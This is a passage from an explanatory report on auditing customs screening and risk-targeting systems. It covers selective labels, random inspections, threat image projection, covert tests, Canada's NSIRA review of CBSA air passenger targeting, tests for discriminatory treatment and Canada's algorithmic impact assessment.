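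Leaving the final decision to staff is easier to defend for this software than for an explosives detector, because screeners can often see whether a marked object is a knife but struggle to recognise bare explosives. Fraport's announcement does not specify whether screeners examine each image before the marks appear or only afterwards, or whether they see every image or only the flagged ones. It also gives no hit rate, false alarm rate or override rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff improve on the software or merely confirm its results.

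### The example suitcase, screen by screen

A customs agency could combine these choices as follows for one suitcase in the worked example. The dog alerted to it before the scan, and the scanner raised an alarm. Suppose tests have shown that officers who read such images without the frame are as accurate as the 2022 screeners were with trays.

1. **The image alone.** The suitcase appears among others that raised no alarm. The officer sees no frame, score, dog result or passenger data. The officer finds nothing suspicious, selects "nothing suspicious" and cannot change this entry later.
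2. **The other evidence.** A red frame appears around an object. Beside it, the screen lists the scanner's alarm and the dog's alert, with a note that the handler had not seen the scan. It also states that the score includes both alarms and the officer's first reading.
3. **The score and recommendation.** The two alarms alone would give a probability of 11.4%. The officer's reading lowers it to 5.8%, so the screen shows "about 6 in 100 suitcases like this one contain contraband". This is still above the threshold of 5%, and the system recommends opening the suitcase.
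4. **The decision.** The officer looks at the framed object, thinks it is a pair of shoes and chooses "leave closed". The screen asks for a short reason, as it would have done if the officer had chosen "open".
5. **The second reader.** Because the officer wants to clear a suitcase above the threshold, the image goes to a colleague, who starts with the image alone and does not know about the alarms or the first officer's decision.

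If the colleague also finds nothing, and the two officers' errors are independent, the probability falls to about 2.9% and the suitcase stays closed. If the colleague marks something as suspicious, it rises to about 22% and customs opens the suitcase.

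## Finding out what the system misses

If customs officers leave a suitcase closed, nobody learns whether that decision was right, and the records show only that nothing happened. Officers mostly open bags they already suspect, so the agency knows the outcome (the "label") only for cases that its own earlier decisions selected. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

### Same seizures, different misses

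Seizure counts and success rates cannot show how much contraband gets through. Two hypothetical airports each receive 100,000 bags and open 564 of them.

| | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Bags opened | 564 | 564 |
| Contraband found | 64 | 64 |
| Success rate of inspections | about 11% | about 11% |
| Contraband in unopened bags | 36 | 640 |
| Hit rate of the whole system | 64% | 9% |

Both airports would publish the same results, although one catches most of the contraband and the other hardly any. A rise in seizures is just as ambiguous, since it can come from better detection or more smuggling.

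Congress requires the US Department of Homeland Security to report how well secondary inspections detect serious violators. According to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the department instead reports substitutes such as seizures divided by referrals. The department explains that officers refer travellers for many reasons, some of them mandatory, and that an inspection can be effective without finding a violation. That is a fair reason not to treat a low success rate as failure. But the ratio leaves out everyone whom officers let through without a secondary inspection, so it can't be used to count the violators they missed.

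Some misses are discovered after police or another agency catch someone with contraband inland. According to GAO's *Land Ports of Entry*, CBP field offices may then check whether that person recently crossed at an official port. If so, the offices review the inspection record and the video. These reviews can explain how a particular miss happened, but they can't show how many misses there were, because nobody knows what share of the smugglers who get past inspection are later caught.

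### What a model learns from officers' findings

By February 2025, BAG-INTEL had a preliminary mock-up of the database that would feed officers' findings to its learning system, according to CORDIS. The database would contain only suitcases that someone had decided to open. Using the findings from those suitcases still seems sensible, since the officers who open them know what was inside.

In the worked example, suppose customs opens only the 564 bags with both a scanner alarm and a dog's alert, and retrains a model on the results. The model can estimate that about 11% of such bags contain contraband, and more data will make this estimate very precise. It cannot estimate how well either alarm predicts contraband on its own, because the data include no bags with only one alarm. If smugglers switched to goods that the dog is not trained to find, those bags would never enter the data, and the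 model would still look accurate.

The way an agency calculates its rates can make this worse. *Inspecting less to inspect better*, which describes risk scoring in West African customs, measures an importer's risk as the number of fraudulent declarations found divided by all the declarations the importer submitted. Suppose two importers each submit 100 declarations. Customs inspects two of the first importer's declarations and finds fraud in both, so that importer scores 2%. It inspects all 100 of the second importer's and finds fraud in ten, so that importer scores 10%. Dividing by the number of inspections instead would give 100% and 10%, although a rate based on two inspections is very uncertain.

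*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves how far wrong retraining can go. In customs terms, its example has two groups of travellers, all carrying contraband. The model selects only the smaller group for inspection, a tenth of all travellers, and every inspection finds contraband. The model has a single adjustable number, so raising one group's score lowers the other's. Retraining pushes the inspected group's score as high, and the other group's as low, as the model allows. With data on all travellers, the best available setting would have given both groups a score of 50%. The retrained model is therefore as far from that setting as it can be, even though no traveller has changed behaviour.

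This case is deliberately extreme, and part of the error arises because the model is too simple to give both groups a high score. A more flexible model would not have that limit, but it would still have no information about the group nobody inspected.

Statistical corrections also struggle when some kinds of case are never inspected. A common method gives more weight to inspected cases that resemble the uninspected ones, but this requires every kind of case to have some chance of inspection. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail when outcomes are known only for selected cases, even if the data include everything that influenced the selection. They propose using experts' consistent judgements to fill in some of the missing outcomes. In customs, this would help if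 officers agree because they are right, but it would add their shared mistakes to the data if they agree because they all learned to watch the same flights.

Many agencies also have too few inspection results of any kind. Singh, Tsai and colleagues (*GraphFC*, 2023) trained fraud models on random samples from about two million inspected import declarations. Performance was fairly stable when at least 30% of declarations had known outcomes, but dropped significantly when fewer did. About 40% of the 90 countries they looked at physically inspect less than 5% of declarations. Because the samples were random, the drop came only from a lack of data. Real inspection records would also have the selection problem.

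### Reserving some inspections for learning

One remedy is to spend part of the inspection budget on cases the model does not rank as the most suspicious. Researchers call this exploration, and they call inspecting the most suspicious cases exploitation. Testing the remedy requires data on the outcome of every case, which customs agencies almost never have.

Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, found such data in three African countries, anonymised as M, N and T, that had inspected nearly all their imports. They replayed several years of declarations week by week, hiding the outcome of each one unless the model selected it for inspection. The simulation began with full inspection and cut the rate in steps to 10%. Each week, they retrained the model on what the simulated officers had found.

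One version inspected only the most suspicious declarations, and another used a tenth of its inspections on randomly chosen ones. The table shows the extra tax each version secured near the end, as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections.

| Country | Share of declarations with fraud | Most suspicious only | 90% most suspicious, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
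| N | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, the random inspections more than tripled the revenue. The inspections themselves could have brought in only about 1% of the available revenue, so nearly all the gain came from what the model learned from them. Trade there had changed considerably. For one group of products, for example, a new country replaced the two main suppliers. A model that selected only what had looked suspicious in the past had little chance of detecting such changes. Kim and colleagues also tried three more elaborate ways of choosing the exploratory tenth, favouring declarations the model was uncertain about. These raised the result in country T only to about 57.6%, so plain random selection provided most of the benefit.

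How much exploration an agency needs seems to depend on how fast its trade changes. In *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021) used a different model and added a fourth country, C. They tested shares of random inspections from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10%. They also tested ADAPT, which adjusts the share based on the model's recent performance and how much new declarations differ from recent ones. The table gives the precision of inspections in the last six months, as a share of the best achievable.

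| Country | Most suspicious only | Best fixed mix | ADAPT | Random only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 26% | 30% (20% random) | 30% | 10% |
| T | 10% | 45% (10% random) | 39% | 10% |
| M | 96% | 96% (none random) | 87% | 2% |
| N | 87% | 87% (none random) | 86% | 10% |

By the end, the model in country T that selected only the most suspicious declarations did no better than random selection. It missed almost all fraud by importers it had not seen before, securing 1.1% of the possible revenue from them, compared with 13.2% for ADAPT. In countries M and N, however, exploration did not help, and in M the adaptive method lowered precision by several points. The earlier study had found small revenue gains in both countries. The results may differ because the studies used different models, and the later study also inspected only 2% of declarations in country M. An agency cannot know in advance which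 kind of country it resembles, and the best mix in the table could be identified only afterwards, so a small amount of exploration seems a worthwhile precaution.

The simulations don't account for how traders would react to fewer inspections, which could change the result. The data come from traders who faced nearly full inspection, while the simulated rate fell to 10%. Traders could react to such a drop, and some might also learn what the model looks for. *Inspecting less to inspect better* recommends choosing a significant share of inspections at random, partly so that neither traders nor dishonest officials can adapt fully to the scoring rules.

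The remedy is harder to apply to suitcases because contraband is much rarer in them than fraud is in imports. Country T received about 16,000 declarations a week, so its random inspections covered about 160 and could turn up as many as 13 frauds. In the worked example, customs can open 600 bags in each batch of 100,000. If it reserves 60 of those inspections for random bags without two alarms, it gives up about three finds among the bags with two alarms. The random inspections would find contraband about once in every 46 batches. Using those 60 inspections on bags that only the dog flagged would produce a find about once in five batches, so choosing uncertain cases could matter more here than it did for imports.

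Customs could also select bags at random, but give more suspicious bags a higher chance of selection. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes this method for insurers, who usually investigate the most suspicious claims and can therefore learn the wrong signs of fraud. A claim with twice the estimated probability of fraud would be twice as likely to be investigated. If customs selected 600 bags this way in the worked example, about 384 would have two alarms, 192 would have one and 24 would have none. Officers would find contraband in about 44 bags instead of 64. That is a large loss, and customs could learn from single-alarm bags while missing less contraband by reserving a fixed number of inspections for them.

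### Opening unflagged bags at random

Besides training the system, random inspections can measure how much it misses. Under the AND rule in the worked example, 99,436 bags pass unflagged, and 36 of them contain contraband. An auditor who does not know how many contain contraband can estimate the number by opening 1,000 of the unflagged bags at random and scaling up the count.

| Contraband bags found in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated hit rate of the system |
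|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 99 | 39% |
| 2 or more | 5% | 199 or more | 24% or less |

The true figures are 36 misses and a hit rate of 64%. The sample cannot produce an estimate close to either figure, because each find in it counts as 99 missed bags.

Finding nothing, the most likely result, does not prove that the system misses nothing. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no hits, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence, an approximation called the rule of three. Here that limit is 0.3%, or roughly 300 of the 99,436 bags. The system could therefore be catching as little as 18% of the contraband and still pass the audit. The limit also assumes that officers find everything in the bags they open. If they find only 70%, it rises to about 430 bags.

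To estimate the number of misses to within 50%, the auditor would have to open about 42,000 unflagged bags. An airport could collect this sample over 42 batches of 100,000 bags, as long as neither the system nor the smuggling changed much in that time.

A better sample takes most of its bags from those with exactly one alarm, because they include 32 of the 36 missed bags. If the auditor takes 800 of these 14,018 bags and 200 of the 85,418 without an alarm, the chance of finding nothing falls from 70% to 16%. Each missed bag found must then be scaled up to its group, so one with a single alarm counts as about 18 bags and one without an alarm as about 427. However, even if all 200 bags without an alarm are clean, there could still be up to about 1,270 misses among the 85,418. A failure that nobody has thought of would most likely be in this group.

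Even a loose upper limit can be useful for retraining. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that needs only a range for the probability of a violation in uninspected cases, and trains the model for the worst case within that range. They proved a bound on how far the resulting model can be from one trained on complete data, and the bound shrinks as the range narrows. In their lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as a model trained on complete data. An agency with no information about uninspected cases has to use a range of 0% to 100%. One that has opened 1,000 unflagged bags and found nothing can use 0% to 0.3%, though only as an average for the whole group.

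### US compliance examinations

The US customs service began auditing itself this way in 1995 with a programme called Compliance Examination, or COMPEX. In its current form for cars, a computer randomly selects vehicles that officers have already cleared, and officers then give them a full secondary inspection. Any violation they find is one that the normal process missed. CBP combines these results with its ordinary findings:

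Estimated violations = violations found normally + (violation rate in the random sample × travellers not referred for secondary inspection)

Interception rate = violations found normally ÷ estimated violations

The interception rate is the hit rate of the whole process, including officers, dogs, scanners and databases, and it cannot be calculated from seizure counts.

GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) reports that customs estimated it caught 20.4% of serious violations at airports and 15.3% at land borders in fiscal year 2000. Its targeted inspections were 15.6 times as effective as random ones at airports and 12.6 times as effective at land borders. Canada's border agency reports a similar advantage for its targeting. Inspectors can be very good at choosing whom to inspect and still miss four in five violations because they inspect so few people. The two airport figures are consistent if inspectors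 checked about 1.6% of passengers.

Those estimates may be unreliable, as GAO found when it observed the programme at Los Angeles airport and the San Ysidro border crossing. One inspector in Los Angeles monitored two lines of passengers but always took the random sample from the same line. At San Ysidro, the programme left out pedestrians and buses, about a third of all international travellers there. Inspectors also gave one vehicle only a brief look, apparently without the required interview and computer checks. Careless random inspections overlook violations, which makes the normal process appear to catch a larger share of them than it does. A larger sample does not correct this bias if the inspections are just as careless.

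The programme was large enough to solve the other problem, that a small sample finds too few cases for a useful estimate. Customs sampled about 12,000 passengers a year at each large airport. If contraband were as rare among them as among the unflagged bags in the worked example, one airport would find only about four cases a year. Twenty airports together would find about 87, enough to estimate the national rate to within about a fifth.

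CBP has since published a compliance rate, which is less informative. From 2015 to 2018, it estimated that more than 99% of private vehicles at land borders complied with the law, against a target of 99.5%. This rate mostly reflects how travellers behave. In the worked example, 99.9% of bags would comply even if customs opened none. CBP also calculates the interception rate but treats it as sensitive. GAO disclosed only that CBP's target for that rate was below what it was already achieving, and recommended a more ambitious target.

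The agency decided against random examinations of commercial trucks because each inspection takes longer and violations are rarer, so the sample would have to be large, as with the suitcases. The audits are least practical where misses are rarest, although a single missed truck could carry far more than a car.

Even the existing programme has stopped for now. Officials told GAO that it would not operate in fiscal year 2026 and that they did not know when it would resume. They had hoped to use it to estimate how many people enter unlawfully at official ports, but the sample was too small.

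Biosecurity agencies in Australia and New Zealand use the same design for air passengers. Officers re-inspect a sample of travellers they have already cleared, looking for food, plants and animal products that should not have come in. Luggage contains these items more often than drugs, so a modest sample can be informative. If one cleared passenger in 100 carried such an item, 1,000 checks would find about ten.

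### Stored images in real scans

With planted tests, nobody has to open thousands of clean bags, because the organisers know where the targets are. About 90 tests are enough to measure a hit rate of 64% to within ten percentage points.

The cheapest way to test for misses is threat image projection, which inserts stored threat images into scans of real bags. Many countries require it at airport checkpoints, and managers use screeners' hit rates to decide who needs more training. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

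Screeners at the European airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* detected 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images of bags. This hit rate doesn't account for how many clean bags they stopped, and it depends on how realistic the inserted images are. If screeners can tell that an image has been inserted, they can score well without being good at finding weapons.

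To check this, 51 screeners rated a random selection of 600 inserted images, and at least 12 of them judged each image. They thought 34% looked wrong in some way. In some images, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or to float at an odd angle. Others showed a situation that made no sense, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where anyone would see it. The problem was mostly with loose items in trays, where 65% of images had such a flaw, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases. That is encouraging for customs, which mainly scans closed luggage. But the images came from older machines with a single view and showed threats to aircraft, so inserted images of tobacco or currency in CT scans would need their own check.

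Customs would also have to decide where in the process to insert the image. If the computer adds it after the detection software has run, no red frame appears, and the test measures whether officers find what the software missed. If officers see only flagged bags, they will never see an image inserted into an unflagged one. In either case, the test covers only the officer's reading of the screen, because a dog cannot smell a stored image and the booking of the bag's real owner is unrelated to it.

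### Covert tests with real objects

In a covert test, someone brings a real object or a false document to the border without telling the staff on duty. The scanner has to produce its own image, a dog has a real odour to find, and officers do not know that anyone is watching. This makes the tests more realistic than projected images, but they are much more expensive, so agencies run few of them.

CBP conducted 213 tests at land borders from fiscal years 2013 to 2018, according to GAO. False documents or impostors were used in 108, while 48 tested scanners and 34 tested dogs. Most of the others concerned biological agents, radiation or counterterrorism teams. CBP withholds the results as sensitive, but the small number of tests also limits what the results can show. With 34 tests, an estimate of the dogs' hit rate would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Even if all seven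 radiation tests had ended in detection, the true hit rate could be as low as 65%.

The agency also analysed only 78 of the 213 tests together to look for common weaknesses. It summarised the rest, including all the dog tests, only by location. Officials said there were too few tests of some types to analyse this way. GAO accepted this reason for those types but recommended a policy of regular analysis, and the department agreed.

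Testing each part separately does not show how much contraband the whole system misses. Under the AND rule, a scanner and a dog that each detect 80% of contraband could together flag anywhere from 60% to 80% of it. The officer may then clear some of the flagged bags, and the cameras may lose track of others.

A test of the whole chain would need a suitcase containing a real target, on a real flight, belonging to a traveller with a plausible booking. The baggage handlers, dog handler and officers would have to treat it as ordinary luggage, and the organisers would record what happened at each stage. Passenger data are the hardest part to imitate, because the organisers must decide what a smuggler's booking looks like. If they copy the patterns already in the risk rules, the rules will flag the tester and appear to work. The trial with actors that BAG-INTEL considered for Madrid could have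 tested most of this chain, but the team would have chosen the actors' travel histories as well as the contents of their suitcases.

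## Auditing records, reasons and unequal treatment

Auditors can use random inspections and planted tests to estimate how much contraband gets through. To find out why customs opened one traveller's suitcase and not another's, and whether it had a good reason, they also need records made at the time of the decision.

### One suitcase in the log

In the earlier screen-by-screen example, the first officer wanted to leave the suitcase closed. If the second officer noticed something in the image, a usable log might look like this (the times and contents are invented).

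| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | Dog alerts. Handler has not seen the scan |
| 14:03 | Scanner raises an alarm. Software stores the image and the scanner's setting |
| 14:05 | First officer sees only the image and enters "nothing suspicious" |
| 14:05 | Fusion model, version 3.2, gives a probability of 5.8%. The threshold is 5%, so it recommends opening |
| 14:06 | First officer chooses "leave closed". Reason: the framed object looks like shoes |
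| 14:08 | Second officer sees only the image and marks an object. The probability rises to 22%, and customs decides to open the suitcase |
| 14:31 | Officers search the whole suitcase and find undeclared cigarettes |

The times matter because the order of events affects how strong the evidence is. If the dog had sniffed the suitcase after the scan and the handler had seen the scanner's alarm, the auditor would have reason to doubt the 5.8%.

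The auditor can recalculate the score the officer saw from the inputs and the model version in use at the time. Officers should correct mistakes by adding a new line, so that the original entry remains.

An outcome entry should state what officers found, whether the system was targeting it, and whether they searched everything. Officers should also make an entry when they find nothing.

The log should also record why customs selected the bag, because some inspections have little to do with risk. CBSA's *Audit of the targeting process in the marine mode* found that staff sometimes referred lower-risk containers to meet minimum volumes at examination facilities. Unless the log marks these referrals and random inspections, they make the risk rules look less successful than they are.

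The log should include all 100,000 bags, even those that no officer reviewed, because without those entries an auditor cannot calculate what share of any group's bags customs opened. Software can write these entries automatically.

### Two cells without an outcome

An auditor can sort the bags by whether the system recommended inspecting them and whether officers did. Suppose officers respond to the 564 recommendations the way the 2022 screeners with trays responded to alarms, and also open 100 other bags on their own initiative.

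| | Opened | Left closed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 102 bags, 37 with contraband | 462 bags, outcome unknown (27 with contraband) |
| Not recommended | 100 bags, 2 with contraband | 99,336 bags, outcome unknown (34 with contraband) |

In practice, nobody would know the figures in brackets. The auditor would see that 36% of the recommended inspections found contraband, compared with 2% of those that officers initiated. But the officers chose those 100 bags from a group in which only about one in 2,800 contained contraband, so they found it about 55 times as often as random selection would have.

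Officers overrode 82% of the recommendations. The log records their reasons but not whether they were right. To find out, customs could open a random 100 of the 462 overridden bags before their owners leave the airport. It would find contraband in about six. That would show that some overrides were wrong, but not whether the true rate was above the 5% threshold.

### Canada's review of air passenger targeting

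A Canadian review shows the consequences of incomplete records. In its *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)*, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent watchdog, examined how the CBSA selects air passengers for closer checks before they land. The review covers the programme from November 2020 to September 2021. The Canadian Press reported on it in November 2023 in *Spy watchdog calls for more information on border agency’s air traveller targeting* (2023).

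In 2019–20, CBSA received passenger data to assess 33.9 million inbound travellers. It selects some of them in two ways. In Scenario Based Targeting, software compares every passenger with written sets of indicators, called scenarios, and selects anyone who matches every indicator in at least one scenario. In Flight List Targeting, an officer chooses a flight that seems risky and then picks passengers from its list.

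An officer then looks up the selected passengers in government databases and open sources, including social media, and may ask other agencies about them. If the concern remains, the officer issues a "target", a notice for airport staff to refer the passenger for secondary inspection. In 2019–20, officers issued targets for only 15% of the passengers selected for this full assessment.

NSIRA read every scenario active on 26 May 2021, but the published version omits how many there were. It also examined the supporting documents for 12 scenarios, along with 83 targets from January to March 2021. Manual selection produced 59 of these targets, and scenarios produced the other 24.

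All the scenarios served purposes that the Customs Act allows. But separate regulations limit the use of booking data to terrorism and serious transnational crime, and the records did not always show that a scenario met this condition. At least 28 scenarios did not establish that the suspected offence was punishable by at least four years in prison, the threshold for a serious crime. At least 20 cited three or more legal grounds for refusing entry without explaining why each was relevant.

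CBSA also had to justify the indicators. NSIRA found an adequate justification for only one of the 12 scenarios, which was based on a clear pattern in a large number of confirmed violations. The documents for the other 11 had several weaknesses.

| Weakness | Scenarios (out of 12) |
|---|---|
| Documents did not mention at least one of the indicators | 11 |
| Too little information to tell whether the indicators came from a representative sample | 11 |
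| CBSA could not find at least one of the documents it had cited | 9 |
| Information was more than five years old | 4 |
| Nothing linked the indicators to a confirmed violation | 4 |
| Unclear how the documents related to the suspected violation | 3 |

One scenario relied on speculative claims in a newspaper opinion piece. The sample of 12 scenarios was small, but if it was random, finding 11 without an adequate justification would still imply that more than 60% of all scenarios lacked one.

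Poor documentation does not prove that the indicators were bad, but in many of the 12 scenarios, fewer than 5% of the matched passengers faced an enforcement action or provided useful intelligence. Three scenarios produced neither in two years. Many led officers to a different problem from the one the scenario was meant to detect.

The results look better when only targets are counted, because about a quarter of them led to an enforcement action or useful intelligence. That share ranged from 4.8% to 72.7% across the sampled scenarios. Officers clear most matched passengers without issuing a target, so an audit of targets alone would leave out most of the people whose records they searched.

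NSIRA acknowledged that a low success rate can be acceptable when a miss would do great harm, as the threshold rule implies. But CBSA did not track the results of random referrals, so it could not show that its targeting did better than random selection. Its successes were also hard to interpret, because CBSA could call an inspection "resultant", its term for successful, without a confirmed violation.

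### Age, sex and national origin

Canadian law prohibits discrimination based on age, sex, or national or ethnic origin, among other grounds. CBSA used these characteristics, or others closely related to them, as indicators. It combined them with indicators of behaviour, partly to avoid selecting people mainly because of these characteristics. This did not always work, because some behavioural indicators closely tracked national origin and others, such as travelling on a passport, were so broad that they excluded few passengers.

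Scenarios can also have a combined effect that is not visible in any one of them. The national security scenarios used different indicators but together focused disproportionately on one type of passenger (the published version omits the description). CBSA regularly reviewed individual scenarios, but NSIRA could not establish whether it also assessed their combined effect.

NSIRA concluded that the programme created a risk of discrimination, but not that CBSA had discriminated, which would have required more data on the people affected. Under Canadian law, an agency that treats people worse on a prohibited ground must be able to justify doing so. If records are missing, CBSA may therefore be unable to defend even a well-founded indicator.

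### Why manual selection was harder to verify

A scenario is a written rule that the software applies to every passenger. A reviewer can read its indicators, see which law it is meant to enforce, and ask for the evidence behind it. In Flight List Targeting, officers instead relied on what NSIRA calls a personal "mental model" of a risky flight or passenger. A general policy required officers to record their activities in notebooks, but the procedures did not specify which steps to document or what to write about each.

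NSIRA therefore had to infer officers' reasons from the 59 targets that followed manual selection. It could learn little from these about why officers first selected passengers, because most selected passengers never became targets. The targets also contained mostly information that officers had found after the initial selection, and the suspected violation could have changed by then. NSIRA could clearly identify terrorism or serious transnational crime as the concern in only 29 of the 59 targets.

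All 59 targets cited a relevant law, but NSIRA could not verify that officers had initially selected the passengers for a lawful purpose. Officers may have had good reasons that they never wrote down, and NSIRA could find so many faults in the scenarios partly because they were in writing. The findings therefore do not show that the officers' choices were worse than the software's.

CBSA could make manual selection easier to check by having officers enter the suspected violation and the indicators that concern them before they look up a passenger in other databases. The entry would then reflect why they chose the passenger, not what they learned afterwards.

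### Recommendations and follow-up

NSIRA made five recommendations:

1. Document how passengers are selected, so that others can verify that each selection was lawful.
2. Justify every indicator with information or intelligence, and keep the justification up to date.
3. Ensure that any distinctions based on protected characteristics are reasonable limits on travellers' equality rights.
4. Strengthen oversight, and update policies and training where needed. Targeting officers had received no specific human rights training.
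5. Collect data on the groups affected, on related human rights complaints and on a comparison group.

It advised CBSA to have a separate unit handle the demographic data, because officers who saw it while selecting passengers might be more likely to discriminate.

The government agreed to all five recommendations, according to the responses NSIRA published. It maintained that justifications existed and that CBSA needed to document them better. The agency promised to require a justification for each indicator and to continue its annual reviews of scenarios. Its response on data described plans for measuring effects on different groups but did not mention the comparison group.

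*Canada Border Services Agency's 2024 to 2025 Departmental results report* gives some follow-up figures. Compared with the previous year, 3% fewer scenarios used age, 1% fewer used the country that issued the travel document, and 1% fewer specified women. The number that specified men did not change. CBSA also planned to make analysts confirm that each scenario respected human rights.

These figures count scenarios, not travellers, so deleting a scenario that matches ten passengers a year reduces the count as much as deleting one that matches 10,000. They also do not show whether CBSA can now justify the indicators it still uses, which was NSIRA's main concern. CBSA's *Departmental Plan 2024-2025* lists the last evaluation of the targeting programme as 2015–16 and the next as 2027–28.

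CBSA's internal auditors found related problems in its targeting of sea cargo. The agency had no formal definition of high, medium or low risk for containers, and had not updated the rules in its main targeting system for ten years, although analysts also used a newer tool that they updated daily. In 2021–22, the targeting centre made about 7,800 quality checks to verify that officers had consulted the right systems and ordered the right type of examination. Such checks can confirm that officers followed the procedure, but not that the indicators predict anything. That year, 1.1% of examinations succeeded, against a target of at least 1.5%.

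### Comparing referral rates

The simplest test for unequal treatment compares how often officers refer members of different groups for secondary inspection. In 2024, CBSA analysed two years of traveller data and found that men made up 56% of those referred, in line with their share of travellers. People in their twenties made up 23% of referrals but less than 15% of travellers, so they were at least 1.7 times as likely to be referred as everyone else.

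CBSA attributes this partly to the number of international students and temporary foreign workers in that age group. That explanation is plausible because officers may have to check their permits, but the referral rate alone cannot confirm it. A gap can result from bias, a real difference in risk, or rules that make some referrals mandatory. Equal rates do not rule out bias, because one group may have given officers less reason for suspicion.

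It is fairer to compare people in similar situations. In its earlier evaluation of how border processing affects different groups, CBSA compared passengers of different citizenships on flights from the same country, so the departure country could not explain any difference in how often officers targeted them for contraband. The evaluators found no sign that officers disproportionately targeted one group that might face racial discrimination, though citizenship only roughly indicates race.

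The evaluators concluded that the agency could "neither prove nor disprove" claims of racial discrimination with its data. They also surveyed frontline staff, and 227 of 922 said they had seen a colleague discriminate against a traveller in the previous two years. Of those 227, 41% had not reported it. Several people may have seen the same incident, so the survey cannot show how common discrimination is, but it suggests that official reports miss much of it.

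### The outcome test and its flaw

Another method, the outcome test, compares how often searches succeed in each group. If searches of one group succeed less often, officers may be searching its members on weaker evidence. The test's practical advantage over comparing referral rates is that the auditor knows the outcomes, because the test uses only people whom officers searched.

CBSA made a similar comparison for flights. Departures from one country, unnamed in the published report, accounted for the most contraband targets but only about 1% of passengers. About 3% of these targets led to a successful inspection, compared with 6% of contraband targets overall. Another country accounted for only 5% of the targets, but 52% of them led to a successful inspection. The evaluators suggested shifting attention away from flights with low success rates.

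The outcome test can mislead because it uses a group's average success rate, while a search threshold is the lowest level of suspicion at which officers would still search someone. If risk is spread differently within two groups, officers can apply the same threshold to both and still have a different success rate for each. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Suppose 2,000 travellers belong to each of two groups, and 50 people in each are carrying contraband. Officers know each traveller's risk accurately.

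| Risk level | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 400 people at 6% | 200 people at 12% |
| Medium | 500 people at 3% | 400 people at 3% |
| Low | 1,100 people at 1% | 1,400 people at 1% |

If officers search everyone whose risk is above 5% in both groups, they treat equal risks equally. But they search twice as many people in group A as in the other group, and those searches succeed half as often. Both tests would wrongly suggest that officers use a lower threshold for group A.

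Now suppose officers really do treat group B more harshly, searching its members above 2% while keeping the 5% threshold for group A.

| Thresholds | Group A: searches | Group A: success rate | Group B: searches | Group B: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for both | 400 | 6% | 200 | 12% |
| 5% for A, 2% for B | 400 | 6% | 600 | 6% |

The success rates are now equal, so the outcome test detects no unequal treatment, even though officers search 400 people in group B whom they would not have searched if those people had been in group A.

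A good decision log allows a more direct test, comparing how officers treated people with the same score. In the second case, officers searched everyone in group B with a 3% risk and nobody in group A with that risk. The auditor can see this only if the log includes the scores of people officers did not search.

The scores also have to be accurate for both groups. If a model learned from biased searches, a score of 3% might correspond to a true risk of 3% in one group and 1% in the other. The auditor would then find that both groups were treated the same at a given score, even though they were treated differently at a given level of risk. Random inspections of both groups could reveal the difference, but many would be needed when contraband is rare.

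If officers judge risk accurately, their threshold still cannot be higher than the average success rate. The 3% rate for flights from the unnamed country therefore suggests that CBSA targeted some passengers on those flights whose risk was 3% or less. An auditor could check whether higher-risk passengers on other flights were left alone. A lower threshold might be justified if the suspected contraband was more dangerous.

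Even when officers apply the same threshold to everyone, they can search innocent people in one group more often than in another. In the first case, they search 376 of the 1,950 innocent travellers in group A (19%) but only 176 of the 1,950 in group B (9%). Whether that is fair is a policy question. Raising the threshold for group A would narrow the gap, but officers would then treat people with the same risk differently depending on their group.

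### What an algorithmic impact assessment can show

Reviews like NSIRA's usually come after an agency has used a system for some time. Canada's algorithmic impact assessment is meant to identify risks beforehand. Departments must complete it when they start designing a system and again before putting it into use. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive requiring this assessment also covers systems that only support a decision.

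CBSA's Export Compliance Dashboard scores export shipments. It also points out missing or unusual data, according to the public summary of its assessment, which CBSA published in October 2025. CBSA's *Using automation to assess the risk of export shipments* explains that officers combine this information with other sources and their own expertise to decide whether to examine a shipment. The agency plans to pilot the tool before using it nationally. The only personal information the tool uses is vehicle identification numbers and business numbers, whereas the Traveller Compliance Indicator scores people.

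The assessment turns a department's answers into one of four impact levels. As the Government of Canada explains, the risk questions are worth up to 169 points and the questions about protective measures up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for protective measures, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level:

- Level I: up to 25%
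- Level II: 26–50%
- Level III: 51–75%
- Level IV: 76% or more

A small difference in the answers can therefore change the level. Suppose a project has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum. It is at Level III if it has 61 points for protective measures, but one more point qualifies it for the deduction, which lowers its risk score to 45% and moves it to Level II. The level affects which safeguards the department must apply, including how much humans must be involved in decisions.

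The instructions also tell departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about protective measures, because the department gets less credit, but for risk questions it makes the system look less risky. A department that has never checked whether its system works equally well for different groups could get a lower risk score than one that has checked and found a problem.

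For systems at Level II or above, experts must review the assessment and its supporting documents, and the department must publish the review or a summary before the system goes into use, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Kaye (2024) reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* that the questionnaire's designers have updated its criteria and scoring since it became mandatory in 2019, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

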